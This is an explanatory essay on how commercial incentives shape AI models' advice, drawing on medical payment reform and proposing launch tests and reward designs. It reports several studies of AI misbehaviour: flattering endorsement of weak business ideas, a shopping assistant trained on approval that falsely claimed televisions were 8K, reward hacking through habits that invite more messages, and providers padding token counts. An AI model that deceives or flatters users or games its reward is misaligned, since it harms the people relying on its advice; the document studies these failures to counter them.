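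People also have their own reasons for sticking with a weak idea. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) reviews research since the late 1970s on escalation of commitment, the tendency to stay with a failing course of action. Explanations include money already spent, a feeling of being nearly finished and personal responsibility for the original choice. All three could affect someone who has spent $15,000 on a houseplant subscription service and is about to launch it.

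Assistants could make this worse if they treated past spending as a reason to continue. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models did so, recommending that users continue failing projects even when stopping had the higher expected value. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) later found almost no such effect in an open model, gpt-oss-120B, which it tested under 12 conditions with 160 replies in each. Mentioning past spending made no difference in nine conditions and changed the answers by at most 1.9 percentage points in the other three.

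That removes one possible source of bad advice, at least for the model tested, but leaves the most important one, which is misjudging the chance of success. An assistant may correctly ignore the $15,000 already spent and still tell the founder that the chance is one in two when it is one in ten. In the test, the model also had only to make a decision, which is easier than disagreeing with a person who has spent the money and wants to go on.

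### What happened when founders got an assistant

Field experiments follow real businesses, although most measure growth. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied 640 small-business owners in Kenya. They gave a GPT-4-based assistant on WhatsApp to a randomly chosen half and a standard business guide to the rest.

Over the next two months, the assistant had no clear average effect on revenue and profit. Businesses that had been doing well before the experiment did about 15 per cent better with it, and those that had been doing badly did about 8 per cent worse. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the negative effect at nearly 10 per cent.

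Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, about two dozen suggestions each, but they used different suggestions. Successful owners tended to pick changes that suited their business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a detergent that car wash customers wanted. Struggling owners more often cut prices or bought advertising, which costs money whether or not it brings in customers. Among struggling owners, about 39 per cent mentioned such changes without the assistant and 51 per cent with it.

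This fits the view of advice as a credence good, because owners who could judge the suggestions gained from them and those who could not were worse off. It also shows that an assistant can harm a business by giving its owner a list of reasonable suggestions, without any flattery. But these analyses of how owners chose were exploratory, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

Otis and colleagues did not report whether the assistant led anyone to close a business or keep one going. An 8 per cent loss might have hastened the end of a bad business, or advice to try one more promotion might have delayed it. The assistant numbered its suggestions, so an owner could easily ask for more detail by typing a number. Such requests made up about five of the 17 messages that the average owner sent. That figure measures use, and nobody checked whether an informed owner would have wanted the extra detail.

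Newer studies are limited in a similar way on this question. *Mapping AI into Production* describes an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, some of which were shown how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. The startups shown this found 44 per cent more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the rest. The most successful tenth gained the most, and marginal businesses gained little. The startups shown the examples also wanted 39.5 per cent less outside investment, which saves founders money but may also mean fewer meetings in which an investor turns down a weak idea.

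*Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (Globerson, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that students on summer entrepreneurship courses who practised with simulated AI classmates designed to challenge them wrote higher-scoring business plans than students who had standard AI tools. The scores measure how well students plan, and a student can write an excellent plan for a weak idea. To measure whether students abandon weak ideas, the researchers could have given them a doubtful idea and recorded how many replaced it.

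### More startups are not proof of more weak ideas

More people are starting businesses in industries where AI can do more of the work. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) found 20 per cent more startup formation in the industries most exposed to generative AI than in less exposed ones. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) attributes the growth mainly to people founding companies alone, and finds no matching rise in high-quality ventures.

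AI reduces the work needed to try an idea, which makes some weak ideas worth pursuing, so people who pursue them with an assistant have not necessarily been talked into bad businesses. The hypothetical project, worth $20,000 if it succeeded, needed 100 more hours at $30 an hour, so it was worth finishing only if its chance of success was above 15 per cent. If an assistant reduces the work to 40 hours, the remaining cost falls to $1,200 and the threshold to 6 per cent. At a 10 per cent chance of success, continuing would have lost the user $1,000 in expectation without the assistant, but gains $800 with it.

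A fully informed person could therefore start more projects, and see more of them fail, without any inducement. A tester has to count the costs that remain when the assistant helps, including the hours spent checking and correcting its work. If those hours come to 70, they cost $2,100, and a project with a 10 per cent chance of success is again not worth pursuing because its expected payoff is only $2,000.

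### Measuring whether people stop

Researchers can count business closures, as they did in an experiment that didn't involve AI. *Learning to Quit?* (Bailey, Fehder and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of short, intensive training for entrepreneurs, with 553 science and technology startups in 12 American co-working spaces. Startups that received the training were more likely to shut down, and did so sooner. Those that survived raised more money and had higher revenue and more employees than surviving startups in the comparison group.

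Bailey and colleagues interpret this as a sign that training helps founders of less viable businesses to quit. If so, good advice increased closures. A company that judged its assistant by how many founders were still working on their projects would count the same result as a failure.

Closures alone can produce the better results among surviving startups. Suppose five strong startups earn $100,000 each and five weak ones earn $20,000 each, an average of $60,000. If three of the weak ones close, the average among the remaining seven rises to about $77,000, although no business has improved. The better results are consistent with founders quitting for good reasons, but they don't show that training improved the surviving startups.

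The same design could test an assistant. Researchers would have experts rate each founder's idea at the start, then randomly assign founders to an assistant trained partly to earn return visits or to one that was identical except for that reward. After a year, they would compare closures between the two groups, separately for weak and strong ideas. Fewer closures of weak ideas in the return-visit group would be evidence that the incentive had kept people going, while fewer closures of strong ideas might be a benefit.

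The trial would have to be large. If 30 per cent of founders with weak ideas would close their businesses within a year using the version without the reward, and 25 per cent using the version with it, researchers would need about 1,250 such founders in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A trial with 553 founders in all could reliably detect only a difference of about 11 percentage points or more.

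No published trial appears to have followed people through months of work on a weak idea while varying the commercial incentive behind the assistant's advice. Researchers have studied decisions that take minutes, conversations about personal problems over three weeks, and the revenue of businesses whose owners had a chat assistant.

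## What payment reform did in medicine

For more than forty years, governments and insurers have been changing how they pay doctors and hospitals, partly to discourage unneeded care. Most of these reforms changed behaviour in the intended direction, but they also gave doctors and hospitals an incentive to err in some other way. Several saved far less money than their designers had hoped.

### Salaries and capitation

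A doctor on a salary earns nothing extra from another visit. In a randomised trial that Hickson and colleagues published in 1987, ten trainee paediatricians received a salary for nine months and eight received a fee for each visit. SUPPORT's research summary *Does how primary care physicians are paid impact on their behaviour?* (2009) reports that visits beyond the recommended number were more common among the doctors on fees, as the theory of induced demand predicts.

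The salaried doctors erred in the other direction, giving each child fewer routine check-ups and being present less often when their own patients came in. Their patients made 83 per cent more emergency visits (0.22 per child, against 0.12 under fees). Yet families rated the salaried doctors higher on access, the only aspect of satisfaction on which the groups clearly differed. The trial included only 18 doctors, so one or two unusual ones could have produced some of these results.

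The size of the fee matters too. Another trial in the same summary assigned 80 paediatricians to capitation, their existing low fees or new higher fees. Over six months, children under capitation had visits at a yearly rate 0.5 to 0.6 higher than children under the low fees, and the rate for children under the high fees was 0.8 to 0.9 higher. A fixed payment can therefore produce more care than a fee, presumably when the fee barely covers the doctor's time. SUPPORT rates this evidence as very low quality.

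Neither trial could establish how much care each child should have received. Hennig-Schmidt, Selten and Wiesen (2011), in *How Payment Systems Affect Physicians' Provision Behaviour*, avoided this problem with a laboratory experiment in which they set the right amount of care themselves. They had 42 medical students choose between 0 and 10 services for each of 15 imaginary patients, who needed three, five or seven. The students kept the profit from their choices, and the researchers converted the patients' benefit into a donation that paid for about nine real cataract operations.

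Under capitation, a student received 12 units of laboratory money per patient, and providing q services cost q²/10. Giving a patient all seven services they needed left a profit of 12 − 4.9 = 7.1, while giving none left the full 12. Under fee-for-service, students earned the most by providing ten services to most patients, regardless of need.

| Services needed | Average given, fee-for-service | Average given, capitation | Benefit lost, fee-for-service | Benefit lost, capitation |
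|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.96 | 3.11 | 15% | 7% |
| 5 | 6.68 | 4.55 | 9% | 15% |
| 7 | 7.16 | 5.54 | 6% | 17% |

Capitation reduced the average number of services by a third, from 6.6, which was too many, to 4.4, which was too few. The healthiest patients did better under capitation. The others tended to do better under fee-for-service, although those differences could be due to chance. The students chose the most profitable quantity only 8 per cent of the time, so money was far from their only motive. But they stood to earn only a few euros, and doctors with more money at stake might behave differently.

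Quebec combined the two kinds of payment in 1999. Hospital specialists who joined its new scheme received 300 Canadian dollars per half day, plus fees that averaged 41 per cent of the old ones. The government wanted them to have fewer unnecessary appointments, spend longer with each patient and do more teaching and administration, which the old fees had not covered.

*Physicians' Multitasking and Incentives* (Dumont, Fortin and colleagues, 2008) followed individual doctors before and after the reform and compared those who switched with those who didn't. Switching reduced the volume of services by 6.15 per cent and raised the average time per service by 3.58 per cent. Time spent on teaching and administration rose by 7.9 per cent. The government had wanted all of these changes, and the longer time per service suggested that care might have improved.

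By contrast, *Healthcare Quality by Specialists Under a Mixed Compensation System* (Echevin, Fortin and Houndetoungan, 2023), a later study of 320,441 patients, found that patients in departments that had switched stayed in hospital 0.75 days longer. Their risk of returning within 30 days with the same diagnosis rose by 17.8 per cent, and their risk of dying within a year of going home rose by 6.2 per cent. Deaths in hospital did not change significantly. An earlier study of a single teaching hospital had found no general rise in readmissions.

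Departments joined only if their doctors voted unanimously to do so, so those that switched may have differed from the rest. Echevin and colleagues adjusted for lasting differences between hospitals and specialties, and in some analyses for patients' other illnesses. But doctors who no longer lost money on slow, complicated cases may have taken on patients who were sicker in ways the records don't show. If the result is right, doctors spent longer on each service while their patients did worse.

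Changing how doctors are paid does not always have a visible effect. Conrad, Maynard and colleagues found no significant relationship between how primary care doctors were paid and how much care members of American health plans used. Members' age, sex and insurance benefits mattered much more.

### A fixed price for each diagnosis

Since 1984 Medicare has paid American hospitals a fixed amount for each patient, based on the diagnosis. Before that, it reimbursed their costs, so a longer stay brought in more money. A hospital now profits from treating a patient cheaply and loses money if the stay is too long.

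*Comparing Outcomes of Care Before and After Implementation* (Kahn, Keeler and colleagues, 1990) covers 14,012 patients with five serious conditions, including heart attacks and hip fractures. Stays became 24 per cent shorter after the payment reform. The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 16.1 to 12.6 per cent, but this exaggerates any improvement, because when stays are shorter, more deaths happen after discharge. The share who died within 180 days of admission, adjusted for how ill the patients were, hardly changed, going from 29.6 to 29.0 per cent.

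Hospitals did send more people home too early. *Effects of Medicare's Prospective Payment System on the Quality of Hospital Care* (Draper, Rogers and colleagues, 2006) reports that the share of patients leaving in an unstable condition rose by 3 percentage points, or 22 per cent. Of these patients, 16 per cent died within 90 days, compared with 10 per cent of those who left in a stable condition. Even if leaving early caused that whole gap, 3 more unstable patients per 100 would mean about 2 more deaths per 1,000 patients. Improvements in treatment could easily have hidden an effect of that size, because hospital care was already getting better and the whole country had switched payment systems at once, leaving no comparison group.

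The fall in the average length of hospital stays was also smaller than it appeared. *Did Medicare's Prospective Payment System Cause Length of Stay to Fall?* (Newhouse and Byrne, 1988) counted all Medicare patients, including those in hospitals exempt from the new system, and found that average stays rose between 1981 and 1984 before falling below the 1981 level by 1985. Ordinary hospitals appear to have moved patients who needed months of care to the exempt ones.

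Paying by diagnosis also gives hospitals a reason to record a more expensive diagnosis, which is called upcoding. In 1988 Medicare changed the rules for pairs of codes that described the same illness with and without complications. According to NBER's *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011), the price of the code with complications rose by 11 per cent on average, and the price of the code without them fell by 6 per cent. In *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, Dafny (2005) found that hospitals responded mainly by moving patients into the codes whose prices had risen most, which brought in an extra $330 million to $425 million a year. She found little sign that they admitted more patients with those diagnoses or treated them more intensively. In the terms used for credence goods, this was overcharging rather than overtreatment.

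Upcoding persists. In five states, the number of hospital discharges coded at the highest severity rose by 41 per cent between 2011 and 2019. *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges* (Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the rise would have been 13 per cent if hospitals had not changed how they coded, and links the difference to $14.6 billion in payments in 2019. Some of the difference may come from honest coding, since hospitals can also earn more by recording real complications that they used to leave out.

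Paying hospitals more once a stay reaches a threshold can encourage them to delay discharge. Medicare pays long-term care hospitals about $13,500 more once a patient's stay reaches a set number of days. Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney found that discharges jump just after that point and that the patients who leave then are relatively healthy, so some could probably have gone home earlier. The researchers found no convincing evidence that the delay affected deaths, so the main harm may be wasted money and time.

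### Bundled payment and shared savings

A hospital paid a fixed price for an operation can still shift costs to whoever cares for the patient next. Bundled payment tries to prevent this by making the hospital responsible for spending across the whole episode of care. In April 2016, Medicare introduced a bundled payment scheme called CJR for hip and knee replacements in randomly chosen metropolitan areas. Providers still billed for each service. At the end of the year, Medicare compared each hospital's average spending, up to 90 days after discharge, with a target. Hospitals below the target could earn a bonus, and from 2017 those above it could owe a penalty.

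The random choice of areas makes this unusually good evidence. *Mandatory Medicare Bundled Payment Program for Lower Extremity Joint Replacement* (Finkelstein, Ji and colleagues, 2018) examined the scheme's first year. In the comparison areas, 33.7 per cent of patients went on to a nursing facility or another institution to recover, and the figure was 2.9 percentage points lower under the scheme (HealthLeaders, 2018). Overall Medicare spending did not differ, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Medicare bundled payments for lower extremity joint replacements*.

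Spending per operation fell over the first two years, but Medicare returned most of the savings to hospitals as bonuses. *Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement (CJR) Model*, from the Medicare agency CMS, reports that payments fell by 3.7 per cent more than in the comparison areas, a gross saving of $146.3 million. Medicare paid out $128.9 million in bonuses and kept $17.4 million, about 12 per cent of the gross saving. The net saving is uncertain, and Healthcare Dive gives a range from a loss of $41.2 million to a saving of nearly $76 million.

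The scheme lost money for Medicare over its first five years as a whole. The Becker's article *10 years after CMS' first mandatory bundled payment model* attributes the loss largely to hospitals that took part voluntarily, an option Medicare introduced in some areas in 2018. For example, if the target is $25,000 and joining is optional, a hospital that already spends $23,000 per operation will join and collect a bonus without changing anything, while one that spends $27,000 will stay out. After the volunteers left, the scheme saved an estimated $112.7 million in its sixth and seventh years, or about $1,142 per operation. This estimate is net of bonuses, which CMS's *CJR Seventh Evaluation Report Executive Summary* describes subtracting from the change in spending.

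Hospitals in a bundled scheme can also save money by avoiding patients likely to cost more. In the first 18 months, the share of high-risk patients did not change noticeably, but the share of patients who had originally joined Medicare because of a disability fell by 0.6 percentage points more than in the comparison areas. Complications did not increase.

Shared savings apply a similar approach to all the care a person receives in a year. In 2009 Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts began offering medical groups a yearly budget for each member under its Alternative Quality Contract. Groups that stayed within budget kept part of the savings, and could also earn bonuses for quality. A 2019 evaluation by Song and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* found that, over eight years, spending on claims for the first groups to join was 11.7 per cent lower than if it had grown as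 it did in comparison states. However, these groups had chosen to join, and in the early years the insurer paid out more in bonuses and shared savings than it saved on claims.

Medicare's own version, the accountable care organization, had smaller effects. McWilliams and colleagues reported in the same journal in 2018 that, after three years, organizations run by groups of doctors had saved Medicare a modest amount even after bonuses, but those run by hospitals had not.

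### Managed care and caesareans

Managed care insurers limit which doctors their members can see, review expensive treatments, and often pay doctors in ways that don't reward extra services. They grew quickly in the United States from the late 1980s, which may explain why caesareans became less common between 1989 and 1996 even though fertility was falling.

*Is there evidence against the induced demand hypothesis?* argues that falling fertility still pushed obstetricians towards surgery, but that the growth of managed care, which took away the extra income from a caesarean, more than offset this. As evidence, it reports that across counties, in part of the period, caesarean rates fell more where managed care had grown more, even after adjustment for fertility, the mothers' risks and the hospitals' characteristics.

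This explanation is plausible, but it relies on the kind of statistical method that wrongly suggested that obstetricians create births. Managed care also tightened supervision. Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues note that most studies of these insurers find shorter hospital stays and fewer operations, but cannot separate the effect of supervision from that of payment. The caesarean rate barely changed in the one plan that equalised its fees for vaginal and caesarean births, which suggests that supervision accounts for some of managed care's effect.

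Managed care may also have gone too far in places, as the extra tears and heavy bleeding in the Californian HMO's hospitals suggest.

### Separating advice from sale

Another remedy leaves fees unchanged but stops advisers from selling what they recommend. Since 1992, American law has generally barred doctors from sending Medicare patients to laboratories in which the doctors have a financial interest. Congress later extended the ban to scans and several other services.

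The law makes an exception for services that doctors provide within their own practices, so that a patient can have a quick test during a visit. A doctor who could no longer profit from a share in a scanning centre could therefore buy a scanner for the practice instead. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, looked at doctors who had begun referring patients to their own scanners in 2009. These doctors ordered about 67 per cent more MRI and CT scans in 2010 than in 2008. Some may have bought a scanner because they expected to need more scans, but other doctors' orders did not rise in the same way.

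In much of East Asia, doctors traditionally sold the drugs they prescribed. South Korea barred most of them from doing so in 2000. The doctors went on strike, and the government raised their fees, which made up for some of the income they lost. Taiwan began a similar reform in 1997 but let clinics keep dispensing if they hired an on-site pharmacist, and many did. Chou and colleagues reported in *Health Policy and Planning* in 2003 that clinics without their own pharmacist prescribed less and spent less on drugs, but total spending per visit did not fall.

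Separating advice from sales also leaves the adviser's habits unchanged. In Lu's experiment, over a quarter of the Beijing doctors prescribed the unneeded drug even when someone else would sell it.

### Paying for measured quality

Insurers can also pay for good care directly, if they can measure it. The simplest method is a target payment, a lump sum for reaching a set level of some service. For example, a practice might earn a bonus for vaccinating 70 per cent of its older patients. At 69 per cent it has a strong reason to find a few more. At 40 per cent it may give up, and at 71 per cent it earns no more of the bonus by continuing.

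The early results were weak. SUPPORT describes a trial in 54 American practices, half of which could earn target payments for flu vaccination. Their vaccination rate was 9.4 per cent higher after a year, a difference that could have been due to chance. Among 313 British family doctors, target payments did not change the trend in immunisation. Giuffrida, Gosden and colleagues concluded in *Target payments in primary care* that the evidence was too poor for a clear answer. They thought a good trial would be easy to design but politically difficult to run.

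In 2004 Britain went much further and tied a substantial part of family doctors' income to more than a hundred measures of quality, such as whether they had checked a diabetic patient's blood pressure. Campbell and colleagues evaluated the scheme in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2009, using records from 42 English practices. At first, care for asthma and diabetes improved faster than before, but care for heart disease, which was already improving, did not improve any faster. By 2007 progress had slowed for all three. For patients with asthma or heart disease, the parts of care that earned no bonus got worse. The scheme also did not reward practices for letting patients see their usual doctor, and this became less common.

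The decline in unrewarded care is what one would expect if doctors have limited time and spend it on the care that earns them money. But every practice in the country could join the scheme, so nobody can be sure what would have happened without it.

### Adding up the harm

Each form of payment rewards some kind of error, so a reform that reduces unneeded care can still leave patients worse off. Whether it does depends partly on how much care the patients need, as the losses in the laboratory experiment show. If 60 per cent of patients need three services, 20 per cent need five and 20 per cent need seven, the average patient loses 12.0 per cent of the possible benefit under fee-for-service (0.6 × 15 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.2 × 6) and 10.6 per cent under capitation. If 20 per cent need three services, 20 per cent need five and 60 per cent need seven, the average loss is 8.4 per cent under fee-for-service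 and 14.6 per cent under capitation.

An insurer would also have to consider the cost, which was 16 per cent higher under fee-for-service. Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues recommend neither system, because the choice depends on how much a society is willing to pay for the benefit.

Outside a laboratory, nobody knows exactly how many services each patient needs, so evaluators have to look at what happens to patients afterwards. In Quebec, counting services or minutes per service would have made the reform look successful, and the possible harm appeared only in readmissions and deaths after discharge. Evaluators have to follow patients wherever they go next, and for long enough to tell a shorter stay from a better recovery. It also helps to use records that the hospital has no financial reason to alter, which rules out many diagnosis codes.

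Easily counted outcomes can leave out much of what patients want from treatment. People have a knee replaced mainly to walk with less pain. Medicare's billing records show whether they went back to hospital or died, but not whether they still have knee pain.

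## Changing the incentives of assistants

It usually takes a government or an insurer to change how doctors earn their money, but a chat company can change much of what shapes its assistant without changing its prices. The easiest place to start is with the figures managers look at before releasing a new version.

### What managers count

A company that measures minutes or return visits could instead count the conversations in which users got what they came for, so that a short visit scores as well as a long one. Teams could still inflate the count by reading requests narrowly. For example, if a user asks for a logo for a houseplant subscription service, the conversation could count as a success once the assistant draws the logo, even if the service will lose money on every delivery.

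Asking users a few weeks later whether the advice was good would catch some of these cases. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* shows why companies tend to use return rates instead. The developers of Ash, a mental health assistant, could not measure changes in depression on a large scale because questionnaires are a burden and people who leave the app stop answering them. But the app logs every return visit automatically.

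If a company surveys 1,000 users and 160 of the 200 who reply are satisfied, it can report 80 per cent satisfaction, but the true share could be anywhere from 16 to 96 per cent. The company should choose whom to survey on the day the assistant gives the advice, and follow up with a random sample of those who don't reply. Even a complete survey would not identify most users whom the assistant wrongly talked out of a good idea, since few of them will ever learn that the advice was wrong.

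A company can also limit how many messages its assistant prompts users to send after it has met their need. The limit should apply to the average across conversations, because any one user may have thought of another question. An assistant could stay under the limit by holding back part of its answer, so raters also have to mark when it could first have met the need.

### An invented launch decision

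Suppose a developer tries a new version of its assistant, variant B, on a random group of users. Scaled up to a million users, the results look like this.

| | Current version | Variant B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who return within a week | 400,000 | 412,000 |
| Weak ideas endorsed in an audit | 35% | 47% |

A manager who saw only the row showing a 3 per cent rise in returns would launch B. But suppose 10,000 of the million users bring the assistant a weak idea, so that B endorses 1,200 more weak ideas. If one in ten of those 1,200 users goes ahead because of the endorsement and loses $1,000 on average, 120 people lose a total of $120,000. To offset this, the 12,000 extra returning users would have to gain an average of $10 each from coming back. If only one in a hundred goes ahead, the loss is $12,000, and an average gain of $1 each is enough.

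The developer can't determine from the audit which case applies. If a failed test on weak ideas blocks a launch, B stays off the market until someone finds out.

B may also be more encouraging about strong ideas. If 5,000 users have a strong idea and B endorses 12 percentage points more of those too, 600 users are affected. If one in ten of them goes ahead and gains $1,000, the total gain is $60,000. That is half of the larger loss, so the launch test should include strong ideas.

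A blocking rule needs a threshold, such as B endorsing 5 percentage points more weak ideas. With 200 ideas per version, the 12-point gap has a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way, so the true gap could be as small as 2. With 800 ideas per version, the margin is about 5 points, and the whole range lies above the threshold. A team that wanted to launch B could run the smaller test and argue that it hadn't shown the gap to be above the threshold. The rule should therefore block the launch unless there is evidence that the gap is below 5 points.

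Developers could get round the rule in other ways. If they compare each version only with the previous one, five releases that are each 4 points worse than the last add up to a 20-point decline, so they need a fixed standard. They may also try many candidates. If the test wrongly passes 5 per cent of bad versions, a developer who tries 20 bad versions has a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes. Testing any version that passes again on new ideas would catch most of the bad ones.

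After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to let such concerns block a launch. It also planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some versions early. These volunteers might well have complained about the flattering update, but they are less likely to include a first-time founder who can't tell that the praise is undeserved.

### Training on what happens later

Launch rules block bad versions, but the reward signal may keep producing them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on human preferences increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are more common among the starting model's highest-scoring replies than among its replies overall. A developer can check for this before training. If 30 of 100 sample replies flatter the user, but 5 of the 10 highest-scoring ones do, training will probably make flattery more common.

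One remedy is to delay scoring an assistant's response until the user knows how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant. A customer might need an 8K television when none of the three on sale is 8K. An assistant trained on the customer's immediate approval learned to claim that some of them were, because the customer left happy.

The researchers trained another copy on simulated hindsight. A larger language model played the customer, decided what to buy, learned whether the product met the requirement, and only then rated the assistant. The simulation of the outcome does not depend on what the assistant said, so the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes.

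They then tested both copies on 200 people, who chose questions from a menu and read prepared answers. The "value" row in the table runs from −1, for buying something unsuitable, to 1, for buying the cheapest suitable product. Buying nothing counts as 0.

| | Trained on immediate approval | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
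| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at ratings given right after the chat would have found almost no difference between an assistant that misled people and one that did not.

These were small models, and whether a television has 8K resolution is easy to look up. Applying this method to weak business ideas would require a simulator that can predict how businesses do. If the simulator gives every café a one in two chance of success, the assistant will earn good scores for encouraging cafés whose real chance is one in ten. Simulated users can also be unrealistic. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) found that training on simulated conversations consistently matched or beat training on single replies only when the simulated user was sufficiently human-like.

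### Rewarding advice to stop

A flat bonus for advising users to stop would produce an assistant that tells everyone to stop, so the reward has to depend on what the project is worth. In the hypothetical $20,000 project, advice to stop should earn a reward if the chance of success is 10 per cent and a penalty if it is 20 per cent.

Developers could also reward accurate forecasts. Suppose the assistant estimates an idea's chance of success and loses points equal to the square of its error, with success counting as 1 and failure as 0. If the true chance is 10 per cent, the assistant loses 0.09 points on average by forecasting 10 per cent (0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1²) and about 0.11 by giving a flattering forecast of 25 per cent.

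If developers penalize an assistant based on how users' projects turn out, it could avoid every penalty by discouraging everyone, because a project that the user drops never produces a result. Developers can close this loophole by training on old projects whose results they already know, because the assistant's advice can't affect those results.

Some training already reduces sycophancy on questions with a right answer. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that training a model's reasoning improved truthfulness by 31.9 to 46.4 per cent. Warning models that the information in a question might be wrong improved it by only 1.6 to 3.6 per cent. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7's improvement on relationships extended to other subjects, though the new training data may not be the only cause.

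### How models exploit a better reward

Removing return visits from the reward signal would not be enough. Ash's developers compared several rewards in simulated conversations, where one model chose among candidate replies and another predicted whether the user would come back. Rewarding predicted returns raised the predicted return rate by 0.78 percentage points, while rewarding only replies that users agreed with raised it by 1.47 points. The developers trust the ranking of the rewards more than the exact size of the effects, but the result suggests that a company could increase returns through flattery without rewarding them directly.

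Other single rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding long messages from users, for example, drew out distress and brooding. The developers settled on a mixture of 26 signals, including returns, users' insights and complaints, which raised predicted returns by 1.54 points with no significant change in distress. They then trained a model on this mixture and tested it for three weeks on about 6,700 real users, while a similar number used the existing version. The share of users who came back after a week rose by 2.60 percentage points, and users also expressed more insight and more positive feelings. The test did not establish whether informed users would have wanted the extra visits.

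The training method mattered as well as the reward. When the developers used the same 26 signals to train a model by trial and error on its own new replies, the average reply grew from 116 to 253 words, and the extra text contributed little. A company therefore has to test the finished model, even if the reward seems sensible.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a similar failure. The reward kept rising during training, but performance on a separate test improved and then declined. The model had learned to ask several questions at once and to offer the user a choice of options, habits that invite another message. Training on whole conversations instead of single replies did not prevent this. Penalising each habit helped, but developers have to notice a habit before they can penalise it.

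### The opposite error

An assistant can also end conversations too soon. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained partly to earn "love" reactions. People often leave these reactions when saying goodbye, so the model learned to say goodbye too. In the most heavily trained version, the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent. That version sometimes closed conversations for no reason and repeated "Bye!" turn after turn. The paper suggests rewarding love reactions only when the reply also scores highly for helpfulness.

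A penalty for messages after the user's need is met could have the same effect. It would also save the company computing costs, so managers might be slow to notice that it had gone too far. Ash's developers saw a subtler version of this effect when they penalised long messages from users. Of all the rewards they tried, this one gave the highest predicted return rate, but users revealed less about themselves.

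A developer can look for this error by counting users who ask the same question again within a day, or who take it to a rival. The second group is hard to detect from one company's data, but the developer could survey users about it. Raters can also check whether a short answer left out something an informed user would have wanted, such as a tax deadline. The developer should report mistakes on weak ideas separately from mistakes on strong ones.

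### Paying by the token, the character or the result

Changing the pricing can remove some incentives that training and launch rules leave in place. Whatever the quality of the advice, customers who pay by the token can't check the bill, because the same text can consist of different tokens and only the provider sees which ones the model produced.

*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "Tangier, Morocco" in four tokens: "Tang", "ier", a comma and "Morocco". A dishonest provider could report smaller pieces, such as "Mor", "oc" and "co", and charge for seven tokens. The customer would pay 75 per cent more for the same text, which is overcharging rather than overtreatment.

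Their audit works as follows.

1. The auditor sends the provider a question and receives an answer with a token count.
2. Using the model's own probabilities, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would normally use for that exact text.
3. The auditor subtracts the estimate from the reported count. For an honest provider the difference averages zero.
4. The auditor keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each answer multiplies it by 1 plus the difference times a small weight.
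5. If the score passes 20, the auditor flags the provider.

Suppose the weight is 0.05 and the provider adds two tokens to every answer. Each answer then multiplies the score by 1.1, so the score passes 20 after 32 answers. An honest provider's score does not tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. In experiments with several open models, the audit caught dishonest providers within about 70 answers. The audit needs the model's probabilities, which companies with secret models may refuse to share.

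Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, look for a way of pricing that makes the audit unnecessary. Showing customers the probabilities would make cheating harder, because an odd split of a word would stand out. But the researchers wrote a program that finds longer splits that still look plausible, and it earned more than it cost to run. They prove that the incentive to misreport disappears only if the price of each token depends on its characters. If all characters cost the same, the customer pays for 16 characters for "Tangier, Morocco" however the provider splits it.

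A provider that charges per character earns more on long tokens than on short ones, since each token costs about the same to produce, but it can set its price to keep the same average profit. If tokens average four characters and sell for $10 per million, charging $2.50 per million characters brings in the same revenue.

Paying by the character still rewards length. A reply that grows from 116 to 253 words, as Ash's did in one experiment, would bring in more than twice as much. The bill would be accurate, but it would include text that an informed customer would not have wanted. Paying by the character also doesn't settle how to charge for hidden reasoning, the text that some models produce before they answer and that customers may never see. Other researchers have developed audits to detect providers that pad this reasoning or secretly substitute a cheaper model.

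A flat fee removes the reward for longer conversations, but the company can then save money by sending hard questions to a cheaper model, and it still earns more when users renew.

Whether payment by result aligns the company's interests with the user's depends largely on which result counts. Suppose the company gets 1 per cent of what the user's project earns. For the project with a 10 per cent chance of paying $20,000, the company expects $20 if the user continues and nothing if the user stops. It therefore gains from encouragement that costs the user $1,000. A share of profits after deducting the value of the user's hours would be fairer, but the company would have to bear part of the losses too, and users could exaggerate their hours. Payment by result suits tasks with a quick and clear test, such as whether a piece of code works.

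### Language models as sellers of expert services

Economists have tested whether market rules can restrain language models that sell credence goods. Each buyer in these experiments is equally likely to have a small or a big problem, and only the seller knows which. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 units and solves only a small problem, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves either. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer, who can instead stay out of the market and keep 1.6.

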